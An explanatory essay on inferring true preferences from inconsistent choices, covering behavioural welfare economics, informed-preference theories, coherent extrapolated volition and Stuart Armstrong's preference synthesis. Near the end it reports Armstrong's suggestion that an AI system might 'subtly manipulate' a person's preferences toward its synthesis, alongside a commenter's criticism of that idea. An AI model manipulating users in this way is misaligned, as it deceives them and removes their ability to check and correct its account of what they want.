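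In 2001 the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to calculate a person's preferences from inconsistent choices. For example, a physician may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, and some of the answers conflict. The physician fits a prospect theory model to the answers. Prospect theory describes how people actually choose, including their tendency to misweigh probabilities and to feel losses more strongly than gains. She then sets the model's values for those two biases to neutral and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

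### Which answer is the mistake?

In an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler reported in 1990, some students said whether they would take a coffee mug or money, for each of a range of sums. Other students received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for each sum. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The usual explanation is that the sellers were thinking about losing the mug, and the choosers about gaining it.

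Being handed a mug first is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues note, this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. An economist using the physician's method could attribute the ratio between the two figures, about 2.3, to loss aversion, reset loss aversion to 1 and arrive at $3.12. That result depends on the decision to call loss aversion a bias. Another economist, who thought that the choosers had failed to imagine owning the mug, could use the same data to defend $7.12. The two groups also consisted of different students, so the experiment shows that the typical valuation changes with the question, not that any one person's choices were contradictory.

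In the second case, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar. The hour at which someone orders is an equally poor reason to want a Mars bar or an apple next week. An observer who treats the choice after lunch as the true preference may simply think that people ought to eat healthy food.

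The third case is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, in a version the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. A person chooses between gambles 1 and 2, and separately between gambles 3 and 4. Each gamble's payoff depends on which of a hundred tickets is drawn.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
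| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. This pair of choices violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to the theory, a rational person gives each prize a utility, multiplies it by the probability of winning that prize and chooses the gamble with the highest total. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of *m* and $2,500,000 a utility of *b*. Then:

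- Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that *m* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*m*, so 0.11*m* > 0.10*b*.
- Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that 0.10*b* > 0.11*m*.

No values of *m* and *b* satisfy both. A consistent person could choose gambles 1 and 3, or gambles 2 and 4, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either pair.

Savage, whose own axioms imply expected utility theory, chose gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw the problem. He then wrote the gambles out as lottery tickets and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. Both choices therefore come down to whether, on the other eleven tickets, he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

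Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage changing his mind, but they point out that he added a third choice to the first two and used it to overrule one of them. Someone who preferred the chance of $2,500,000 in that third choice would have kept gamble 4 and given up gamble 1. Savage also made the correction himself, using a theory he already accepted. An economist who corrects someone else's choices can't assume that person accepts the theory or would resolve the conflict as Savage did.

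It isn't clear that people who choose gambles 1 and 4 have reasoned badly. The physician's method would attribute their choices to a distorted sense of probability, because the step from 99% to 100% seems to affect them more than the step from 10% to 11%. Yet they have just read the probabilities and could presumably repeat them correctly. Judged by expected utility theory, they act as if they held false beliefs, but some other theories of rational choice allow this pattern.

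### A rational agent with no psychology

According to Infante and colleagues, purification relies on an odd picture of a human being, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but faults in the shell leave it with poor information, botched calculations and decisions that it can't carry out. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent would have chosen if the shell had worked properly. Infante and colleagues argue that economists' method proceeds as if people were built this way, though economists don't believe that they literally are.

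Nobody has explained how the inner agent forms its preferences. Behavioural economists have detailed accounts of how hunger, attention and the fear of loss affect choices, but they treat rational choice as what remains without those influences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to this in 1996, arguing that rational behaviour needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational behaviour does. For example, cafeteria customers give more weight to the attractions of whichever food is displayed prominently, whether cake or fruit. The psychology is the same in both cases, and it gives no basis for saying that one display rather than the other reveals what customers really want.

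A person with no faults of reasoning, memory or self-control might still choose inconsistently. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no way to calculate how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. If his reasoning doesn't settle the matter, he still has to choose, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front. He breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it, so his choice may depend on the display as much as Joe's does.

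A defender of purification could answer that a rational person has to rank all the options and stick to the ranking. The usual argument is that a trader could otherwise sell him a series of attractive swaps that left him back where he started with less money. Infante and colleagues reply that there are other ways to avoid this. A man who refuses every trade can't lose money to the trader, though refusing every trade isn't the same as having a consistent ranking. And if SuperReasoner did have to settle on cake or fruit once and for all, he might have to choose arbitrarily, in which case the cafeteria director would learn nothing from his choice about what Joe wants.

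This argument shows only that flawless reasoning might leave context dependence in place. Sometimes better reasoning would remove it, and Infante and colleagues give an example. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Suppose a household uses 3,000 units of electricity a year. One supplier charges £100 plus 25p a unit, or £850 a year, and another charges £250 plus 18p a unit, or £790. If the household picks the first supplier, it pays £60 more for the same electricity, which can reasonably be called a mistake.

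Unlike mugs and Mars bars, the tariffs have an objective ranking, from cheapest to most expensive, that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings or attention. An observer still has to assume that the household would rather pay less, but hardly anyone would dispute that. The assumption would be less safe if the more expensive supplier had better customer service or bought more wind power, since the household might think that was worth an extra £60.

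### Joe in front of the mirror

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) rejected the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. In his version of the cafeteria example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and he deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets. An observer can then conclude that Joe really prefers fruit without supposing that an agent inside him has weighed everything up.

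In *‘On the Econ within’*, a rejoinder that borrows Hausman's title, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe Joe in more detail. He cares about both his health and small pleasures, and he admires resolve but thinks there should be room for spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks the cake is worth it, and he would regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Asking Joe which mood reflects his true self might not help, since his answer could depend on whether he was in the cafeteria or at the mirror.

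The rejoinder succeeds partly by changing the example. Its version of Joe endorses his choice while he is eating the cake, so his later regret is just a second opinion formed in a different setting. Hausman's Joe might say that he would rather not be eating cake even when he is hungry and the cake is in front of him. His opinion in the cafeteria would then agree with his opinion at the mirror, and it would be fair to call eating the cake a mistake. Presumably there are people of both kinds, and an observer who questions Joe only at the mirror can't tell which kind he is. Regret is better evidence of a mistake when someone expresses it in a setting that tempts him the other way.

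Hausman also suggests that experimenters could discover people's preferences by presenting the options without bias. But it is hard to decide which presentation is unbiased. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options or to put a price on each one. Infante and colleagues point out that, for some pairs, these two methods produce systematically different preferences, and neither method is obviously biased.

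### Coherence without an inner agent

One can also defend purification without specifying how a person would arrive at her corrected preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* takes this approach, citing the philosopher Lukas Beck (2023). For Beck, purified preferences are the ones a person would have if her attitudes fitted together, with as few other changes to her mind as possible. She could have reached them by reasoning, because a friend pointed out the conflict, or by luck.

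Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this means choosing fruit over cake, and believes the choice is up to him. If he still intends to have the cake, his attitudes are inconsistent. Replacing that intention with an intention to have fruit removes the inconsistency, so on Beck's account Joe's purified preference is for fruit. Beck compares Joe with a more consistent version of himself and makes no claim about hidden mental processes, so the account avoids the charge of bad psychology.

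But Joe could also become coherent with a single change by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Beck acknowledges this problem and proposes to break such ties with commonly accepted beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that being healthy is generally good for people. Joe's own preferences would outweigh these beliefs if his preferences were coherent and well informed, so the beliefs matter only when coherence leaves more than one candidate.

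The tie-breaker may give the right advice about Joe's lunch, but it does not come from Joe. Beck can accept this because he treats preferences as evidence about welfare. The tie-breaker is less useful for finding out what Joe himself prefers, since a different belief about welfare could have favoured cake. Other cases may have no tie-breaker. A student who would sell a mug for no less than $7.12, but would take $3.12 instead of a mug, could become consistent by changing either figure, and there are no commonly accepted beliefs about how much a mug contributes to a good life.

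*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* replies that critics exaggerate the ambiguity. When a person's willingness to pay depends on how someone frames the question, economists can often still set upper and lower bounds on it. For this student, they could safely say that the mug is worth more than $2 and less than $10. Those bounds imply that she should buy the mug at $2 and not at $10, but they don't settle whether she should buy it at $5.

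### Correcting means but not ends

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), the philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts much of the critique but thinks that some corrections are still justified. She wants economists to measure people's welfare by what those people themselves care about. She begins with a dilemma about "true" preferences. If they already exist in a person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, like a smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she wouldn't. That description doesn't fit people who choose gambles 1 and 4 well. If true preferences are only what the person would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read any more, but that is no reason for an ignorant person to stop reading.

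Thoma proposes looking beneath preferences to people's desires for particular features of the options, such as taste, healthiness and low cost. On this view, people often combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. They can make a mistake if they misunderstand the options and pick something that serves their desires badly. If they understand the options, two conflicting choices may both be permissible ways of balancing vague desires. It may then be indeterminate which option is better for the person. Thoma uses this idea to defend an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which ranks only the options that a person chooses consistently.

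This gives sensible results in the cases above. The household that chose the more expensive tariff wanted cheap electricity and misunderstood the prices, so an observer can correct its choice by its own standards. The students with the mugs don't seem to have misunderstood anything, so neither of their valuations needs correcting. The snack orders may or may not need correcting. Suppose a worker late in the afternoon orders a Mars bar to eat after lunch next week. If he wrongly expects to be just as hungry then, he has a false belief that someone could point out. If being hungry only makes chocolate seem more appealing to him, there may be no false belief to correct. His order would be the same in both cases, so an observer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as his own account of why he chose it.

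Thoma admits that correcting people's choice of means is still paternalistic. She asks why economists who defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them shouldn't also defer to people who are wrong about how to get what they want. Economists who respect choices because people usually know their own interests can answer that this isn't true of someone who has misread a tariff. The question is harder for economists who respect choices because people have a right to run their own lives.

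In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) find no consensus among economists on any of these approaches and argue that theorists should state openly which values they rely on. That advice would suit the physician with the unconscious patient, because she has to choose a treatment whether or not the patient had a true preference. Infante and colleagues suggest that she could use the corrected model but claim less for it. They compare her to an economist whose model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home. Some job seekers have two homes and some have none, so the economist assigns each of them a single home more or less arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where they live. The physician could likewise correct her patient's answers without claiming to have discovered the patient's true preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues themselves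 concede that it is controversial whether true underlying preferences exist.

### Axioms for AI systems

An AI system that learns from people's choices will learn from their inconsistent choices too. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) propose that, where possible, developers align AI systems with explicit axioms instead of observed human behaviour because, they argue, people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting on them.

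Their main example is transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Although people agree with this principle, they often violate it, especially when they have many options. Rodemann and colleagues think that these violations usually happen because people lose track, and that a system trained to imitate them would copy their confusion without serving their interests. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* offers some support for this, citing experiments which found that people tend to be willing to revise intransitive choices when they realise what they have done. An observer who holds people to transitivity is therefore usually holding them to a principle they already accept.

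But agreeing on the principle doesn't determine which choice to revise. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method of questioning that makes intransitive answers impossible. Once a user has said that she prefers A to B and B to C, the program records that she prefers A to C and never asks her about that pair. Suppose that she would have chosen C over A if the program had asked, so that her preferences go round in a circle. The ranking she ends up with then depends on which two questions come first:

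| Questions the program asks | Answer it fills in | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B or C, then C or A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C or A, then A or B | C over B | C, A, B |

All three rankings are transitive, and each puts a different option first. The method hides the inconsistency without finding the mistake. A program that asked all three questions could show the user the circle and let her decide which answer to change. This would take longer, but she would make the correction herself, as Savage did.

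Rodemann and colleagues also describe a test of their idea on text written by GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They compared two methods of picking each successive word. One scored higher on a measure built from explicit criteria for coherence and lack of repetition, while the other scored higher on resemblance to human writing. Human evaluators favoured the first method, by 66% to 34% for coherence and by 59% to 41% for fluency. So an AI system that imitates what people write may not give them what they like to read. But the evidence that the explicit criteria were better came from the evaluators' stated preferences, so the case for rules over observation here still depends on observing people.

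The proposal is also most convincing for axioms that nearly everyone accepts. A developer who went beyond transitivity and built in the axioms of expected utility theory would have to treat anyone who chose gambles 1 and 4 as mistaken. Savage accepted those axioms but admitted that he still felt attracted to his original choices.

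## Would more information and reflection settle which preference is correct?

Savage thought his choices over and then changed one of them. Philosophers and economists have used cases like his as the basis for a standard under which a person's correct preference is the one she would hold if she knew more and reasoned better. It is hard to say which improvements count and to show that they lead to a single answer.

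### The better-informed self

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between people's manifest preferences and their true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social policy to serve true preferences, but he excluded any that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they were. He based that exclusion on a moral judgement, not on further information.

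A true preference in this sense can be useless as advice, as in Thoma's example of the reader who already knows everything in print. The philosopher Peter Railton had avoided this problem in 1986 by defining a person's good as what that person would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing the means to his ends. The informed self therefore acts as an adviser, who would want his ignorant counterpart to keep reading even if he had no use for a library himself.

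Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The actual Lonnie has never shown this preference, but it plausibly serves him better than his craving, because it follows from facts about his body and his own wish to feel well.

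Railton asks for vivid information because a list of facts may not convey what a life is like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could meet this requirement when the options are whole ways of life, because the adviser would need first-hand experience of each to compare them fairly. One option might be the life of an Amish woman who knows little of the outside world. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what her life is like, so an adviser who remembers a career in the city can't experience it as she does. Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia before each new life and restoring all her memories at the end. But she would still have to judge from one particular state of mind, and he doubts that she could judge every life fairly from it. He adds that someone with such vast experience might view her ordinary self's life as many people view life with severe brain damage,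 and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no one could be this adviser. How a life feels depends on the temperament and concerns of the person living it. An adviser who understood both a nun's life and a gambler's from the inside would need the traits of both, and no single person can combine them. Even if such an adviser were possible, Rosati asks why its wishes should have any authority over the woman it started from. All that information would have changed its character, and she might reasonably regard it as a stranger.

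Both objections are weak in Lonnie's case, because he needs to learn only one fact about milk, and learning it wouldn't make him a different person. The objections are strongest for choices such as whether to have children or enter a convent, where a person's stated preferences may also be the least informed.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious use of the idea: deciding what a very powerful AI system should do for humankind. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Fred asked for box A only because he was wrong about a simple fact, and he would regret taking it, so giving it to him wouldn't really help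 him.

Yudkowsky then extends this from Fred to everyone. He describes coherent extrapolated volition, in what he calls poetic terms, as our wish under a series of conditions. The table lists his phrases in order.

| Yudkowsky's phrase | What the AI system would do |
|---|---|
| If we "knew more" | Work out what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was |
| "thought faster" | Allow for better or longer thought, as when another week's thinking would show Fred a simpler way to reach a banana |
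| "were more the people we wished we were" | Take account of how Fred would like to change, for example by outgrowing his hatred of a man he plans to kill |
| "had grown up farther together" | Extrapolate people in one another's company, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made |
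| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Weigh the strength and clarity of wishes as well as their number, so that a strong preference of 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Count only the desires that people would want it to count |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure revise or replace itself |

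Yudkowsky expected some volitions to be hard to extrapolate, and named three ways this could happen. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best forecast is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, Fred would reject the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would agree to box B at once, but he might need years of education before he accepted other conclusions, and he would never understand some of them.

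Yudkowsky thought that distant conclusions should carry less weight, especially when they call for positive action. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-off future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He didn't think this would be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably be a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He set a stricter limit for dealings between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend who goes on claiming to act on Fred's volition shouldn't be believed.

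### The order in which people learn

Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who lives on remote islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI system to look like. He admits that Fred would need years of lessons before he could answer. By then there would be many possible Freds, who would probably write different programs, and the present Fred might not recognise any of them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could end up entirely off. An education that turned the hunter into the scientist would have given him new interests, and it's hard to see in what sense he had wanted to know about the board all along.

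In *The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky describes his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have if he had heard all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". A reader named Marcello, commenting on the series that includes the essay, saw no particular reason to expect coherence. The order in which people hear arguments, and their mood at the time, can affect which arguments they come to trust. A small early difference could grow until two reflections starting from the same person reached very different conclusions.

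In an invented example, a woman can't decide whether to move to a village. The evenings there are peaceful, which is worth 4 points in favour of moving, but her friends would seldom visit, which is worth 3 points against. She halves the weight of any consideration that goes against the way she is already leaning.

| What she learns first | Score so far | Score once she knows both | Her conclusion |
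|---|---|---|---|
| The evenings are peaceful | +4 | 4 − ½(3) = +2.5 | Move |
| Friends would seldom visit | −3 | −3 + ½(4) = −1 | Stay |

She ends up with the same information in either order, but wants opposite things. Harsanyi could reply that she hasn't reasoned carefully. If she gave both considerations full weight, the score would be 4 − 3 = +1 in either order, and she would move. That's a good reply if the half weight is a bias. But the half weight might also reflect a change in what she cares about. After a month of imagining quiet evenings, she may want company less, and counting her friends' visits at full weight would then reflect her old preferences. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an observer needs a normative assumption to tell a mistake from a change in what she wants.

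The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that there may be no "canonical" way to scale a person up, which makes it harder to say what someone would want if they thought faster. Engineers could give Fred a larger memory, more patience or a stronger dislike of contradiction, and each version might want different things. A friend of Ngo's objected that a contradiction in someone's moral preferences would break the thinking of a much larger mind. Ngo answered that moral preferences are more like tastes in food, and that a far more intelligent being might still consist of loosely connected parts, as people do. Treating a person as having a set of beliefs and goals works well in everyday life. Ngo wondered whether doing the same with a vastly improved person is like using Newton's physics where relativity is needed, which goes wrong only in extreme cases, or like a caveman using his physical intuitions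 to reason about outer space.

Ngo has since changed his mind about much of this, and says he now basically endorses something very close to the view he was criticising, that intelligence and morality are more like physics. But his change of mind doesn't supply the missing method for deciding which larger Fred is the right one.

### Acting where reflections agree

In July 2024, members of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, argued over whether these objections are fatal. A critic had collected them, including Marcello's and Ngo's, and concluded that the idea of an AI system aligned with a person's values was confused.

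One reply drew on Yudkowsky's answer to Marcello, that an AI system should act only where coherence exists. In the case of the village, an assistant would notice that the two reflections disagree and leave the decision to the woman. But if she asked for a particular house without knowing that it floods every winter, she would presumably reject it in either order, and the assistant would have good grounds for saying that she doesn't really want it. The critic answered that reflections might agree on very little or nothing. He conceded that any extrapolation would produce some set of wants, but said that those wants might be almost arbitrary, and that the improved person could be improved again in a new direction. Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation, so both sides are guessing how much agreement there would be.

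Another participant suggested using extrapolation to find a direction, then going only part of the way. He expected a fairly consistent result from someone twice as intelligent, thinking for ten times as long with ten times as much information, even if endless further improvements never converged on a final answer. He compared the problem to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows in its floor. Stopping early would help with Ngo's problem, because the choice of improvement matters less when the improvements are modest. It would help less in the case of the woman considering the village, because her two reflections diverge after only two facts.

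Other members were content for reflection to lead to more than one answer. One of them, orthonormal, imagined emulating 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano, who would live together comfortably and discuss what an AI system should do until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different futures, but orthonormal would consider a random draw from them a pretty good outcome. Many answers can be acceptable even if others, such as filling the universe with paperclips, are not.

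Someone choosing a future could reasonably take that position, but they would have to give up the claim that one preference is correct. If the woman would be happy in either place, an assistant that arranged the move would do her no great harm. It would still be wrong to tell her that she *really* wants the village, because an equally good process of reflection would have led her to stay in town.

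Part of the exchange concerned whether people have any coherent preferences to start from. A defender of extrapolation told the critic that, if he had none, he should send over all the money in his bank account. The critic replied that he had preferences, including one for keeping his money, but that they were probably inconsistent and that he could act on them without endorsing them on reflection. The defender then argued, more persuasively, that people already regard some of their preferences as more considered than others and have views about which kinds of reflection improve them. Someone who notices that she keeps losing money through inconsistent trades, and stops, has become more coherent by her own standards, though nobody becomes perfectly coherent.

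In ordinary life, a person's own views about reflection do seem to help settle which of her preferences is correct. A woman may trust what she decides after a night's sleep more than what she decides in an argument, and her own trust gives an assistant that knows this a reason to prefer what she says after sleeping. But her views about reflection may be as unsettled as her other views. She might approve of both a year at university and a year in a monastery as ways to reflect, but want a different life after each.

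### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong relies much less on imagining an improved person and starts instead from what someone says. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, he criticises methods built on the assumption that people know their own reward function and need only communicate it to a machine. He thinks people have many partial mental models, each with clear preferences, and that a stated preference is a simplification of whichever model the speaker has in mind at the time.

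If an AI system asks a man what he really wants, he might say money, and say he is sure. A system that assumed he knew his own reward function would then try to maximise his money. One that treated his answer as a simplification would ask whether he would still want money without the things that usually go with it, for example if he couldn't buy anything and everyone despised him. If he says no, his first answer was wrong only because it was incomplete, and he has corrected it himself. An inferred preference could therefore improve on a stated one without implying that the speaker is irrational.

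Armstrong set out the full proposal in a research agenda, which he discussed in the podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019). He looks for preferences in people's mental models, not in behaviour alone, and acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are "I wish I was rich" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. The system also estimates how strongly the person holds each preference.

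Most of the partial preferences the system needs won't be in the person's mind at any given moment, so it has to ask her or predict her answers. Armstrong limits it to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't take her far from her ordinary state of mind, because a long conversation could create preferences she didn't have before. This restriction is a response to the kind of drift that worried Marcello, but it gives up some of the reflection that Yudkowsky wanted.

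The system then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up:

U(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) is how well outcome *x* satisfies preference *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that preference. Meta-preferences adjust the weights. For example, the woman who asked for long articles but watched videos might give a weight of 5 to relaxation, which favors videos, and 4 to being informed, which favors articles. She would then prefer videos. But she also wishes that easy relaxation mattered less to her. If that wish reduces the weight of relaxation by a tenth, to 4.5, she still prefers videos, but if it reduces the weight by a third, to about 3.3, she prefers articles. Armstrong, like Franklin and colleagues, wouldn't let a weak meta-preference automatically overrule a strong ordinary preference, but somebody still has to decide how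 much a meta-preference of a given strength should reduce a weight.

Armstrong's method of synthesizing a person's preferences removes factual mistakes. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system records his wishes for happiness and respect, and steers him away from her if he is deluded about what dating her would bring. But Armstrong says that the synthesis of a bigoted or selfish person's preferences will be bigoted or selfish, so his standard is about what that person wants rather than what is right.

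He also distinguishes the result from reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has revised her preferences and meta-preferences until they fit together. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that very simple preferences reach this state easily. Somebody who cared about nothing would be in perfect equilibrium. If many different minds reach the same simple equilibrium, he takes that as a sign that the process has discarded most of what they cared about. Agreement between reflections therefore doesn't prove that they are correct, since each might have discarded the same awkward preferences.

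Armstrong thinks the hardest part is that people's preferences are underdefined. He gives the example of an elected leader who starts to behave like an authoritarian. People think they should resist tyranny and accept the results of democratic elections, but this case has features of both, and they may never have considered anything like it. Until they do, they have no partial preference about it to collect. He concludes that people should avoid futures so strange that their moral categories stop working. His later work, which he discussed on episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), is about how an AI system could sensibly extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, such as whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

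### Does the method find an answer or create one?

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Charlie Steiner, who shares Armstrong's aims, doubts that the proposal has reached the difficult part. He suggests that much of the work is hidden in the step of collecting partial preferences. To learn what a man means by wanting money, a machine has to recover the mental model behind the word, which would already require it to understand people roughly the way they understand each other.

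Steiner is also wary of relying on meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine took them literally. A man might declare that only logical preferences should count, without noticing that this would exclude his love for his children. Armstrong would answer that the man's love is a strong preference and his remark a weak one. That answer works if the man doesn't mean the remark very seriously, but a philosopher who had spent years defending the principle might hold it strongly enough to override his love for his children.

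Steiner's broadest complaint is that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features for computers to look for, then got better results from large models that learned their own. He compares Armstrong to an engineer who draws the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. Large language models have since picked up much everyday knowledge about what people value without separate modules for it, which supports his complaint. But Steiner doesn't think making models larger is enough. A model that learns only to predict people may describe them at a level closer to biology, where nothing corresponds to what they mean by a word like "healthy". That hardly matters with today's technology, but with more advanced technology, a man who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, and a system that had learned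 to preserve his organs would refuse to help him.

A commenter proposed a simpler remedy: the machine could find cases where its possible interpretations disagree and ask the person about them. Armstrong's system does something similar with the man who wants money. Steiner replied that people can't reliably say what they value about situations far from their experience, so the machine couldn't rely on their answers in the cases where they would be most useful.

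Armstrong acknowledges that his method creates an answer. He writes of synthesising a person's preferences because he doesn't believe there is a finished set to discover, and he thinks it would be dangerous to assume that there is. One commenter on the agenda added that, once designers have chosen a procedure and a way of modelling people, there are no "actual preferences" for the machine to check its result against. Armstrong agreed that this was one of his reasons for not speaking of learning preferences.

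Still, some parts of an inferred preference are facts about the person. The man wouldn't want a fortune that bought him nothing, and a designer who weighted his preferences differently would reach the same conclusion. But whether the woman prefers articles to videos depended partly on the designer, who decided how much her wish reduced the weight of relaxation. Armstrong hopes that the many arbitrary choices in his procedure won't matter much, at least for avoiding disasters. Varying them would test this. An observer could fairly attribute the results that stayed the same to the person, but would have to admit to having chosen the ones that changed.

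Armstrong also expects that when an AI system tells someone what she really prefers, she is likely to reject the answer, partly because she dislikes hearing it from a machine. He suggests involving her in building the synthesis and refining it as she responds. He adds that if the designers were confident that the result was safe, they might want the system to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the system shouldn't simply let her change the result, and warned that she would trust it less if she found out about the manipulation. Her response is also one of the few available tests of whether the synthesis has left out something she cares about. If the system has steered her into agreeing, her agreement is no evidence that the synthesis describes her preferences correctly.

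## How stable are the preferences people express?

Armstrong's system would build on what people tell it, and even the most ambitious kinds of reflection start from what somebody wants now. Both have a problem if people answer the same question differently when asked again. Researchers have been testing this since the 1950s and have found that people often change their answers, though it is harder to find out why.

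### Answers without opinions

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers from the University of Michigan put the same policy questions to the same Americans. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. Random answers would have produced about 10 in 20. People's party loyalties were much steadier than their views on policy.

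Converse thought that many people had no opinion and gave an answer anyway, which researchers now call a non-attitude. He proposed a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Suppose that 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question twice, and that 30 have a fixed opinion while the other 70 answer at random. About 35 of those 70 will give the same answer both times, so about 65 of the 100 will look consistent.

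Converse used a third interview to test the model. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so their second answer should not help predict their third. On the question about power and housing, the correlation between the switchers' second and third answers was 0.004, where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. For people who had not switched, the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 and Converse found 0.49. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question.

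Converse had picked that question because it seemed the most likely to fit his model. The others fit less well, perhaps because a few people had changed their minds. The same figures could come from people who cared a great deal about the question but were exactly torn. Converse dismissed this as absurd, since nearly everyone without a firm view would have to be perfectly balanced. He also found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers about it.

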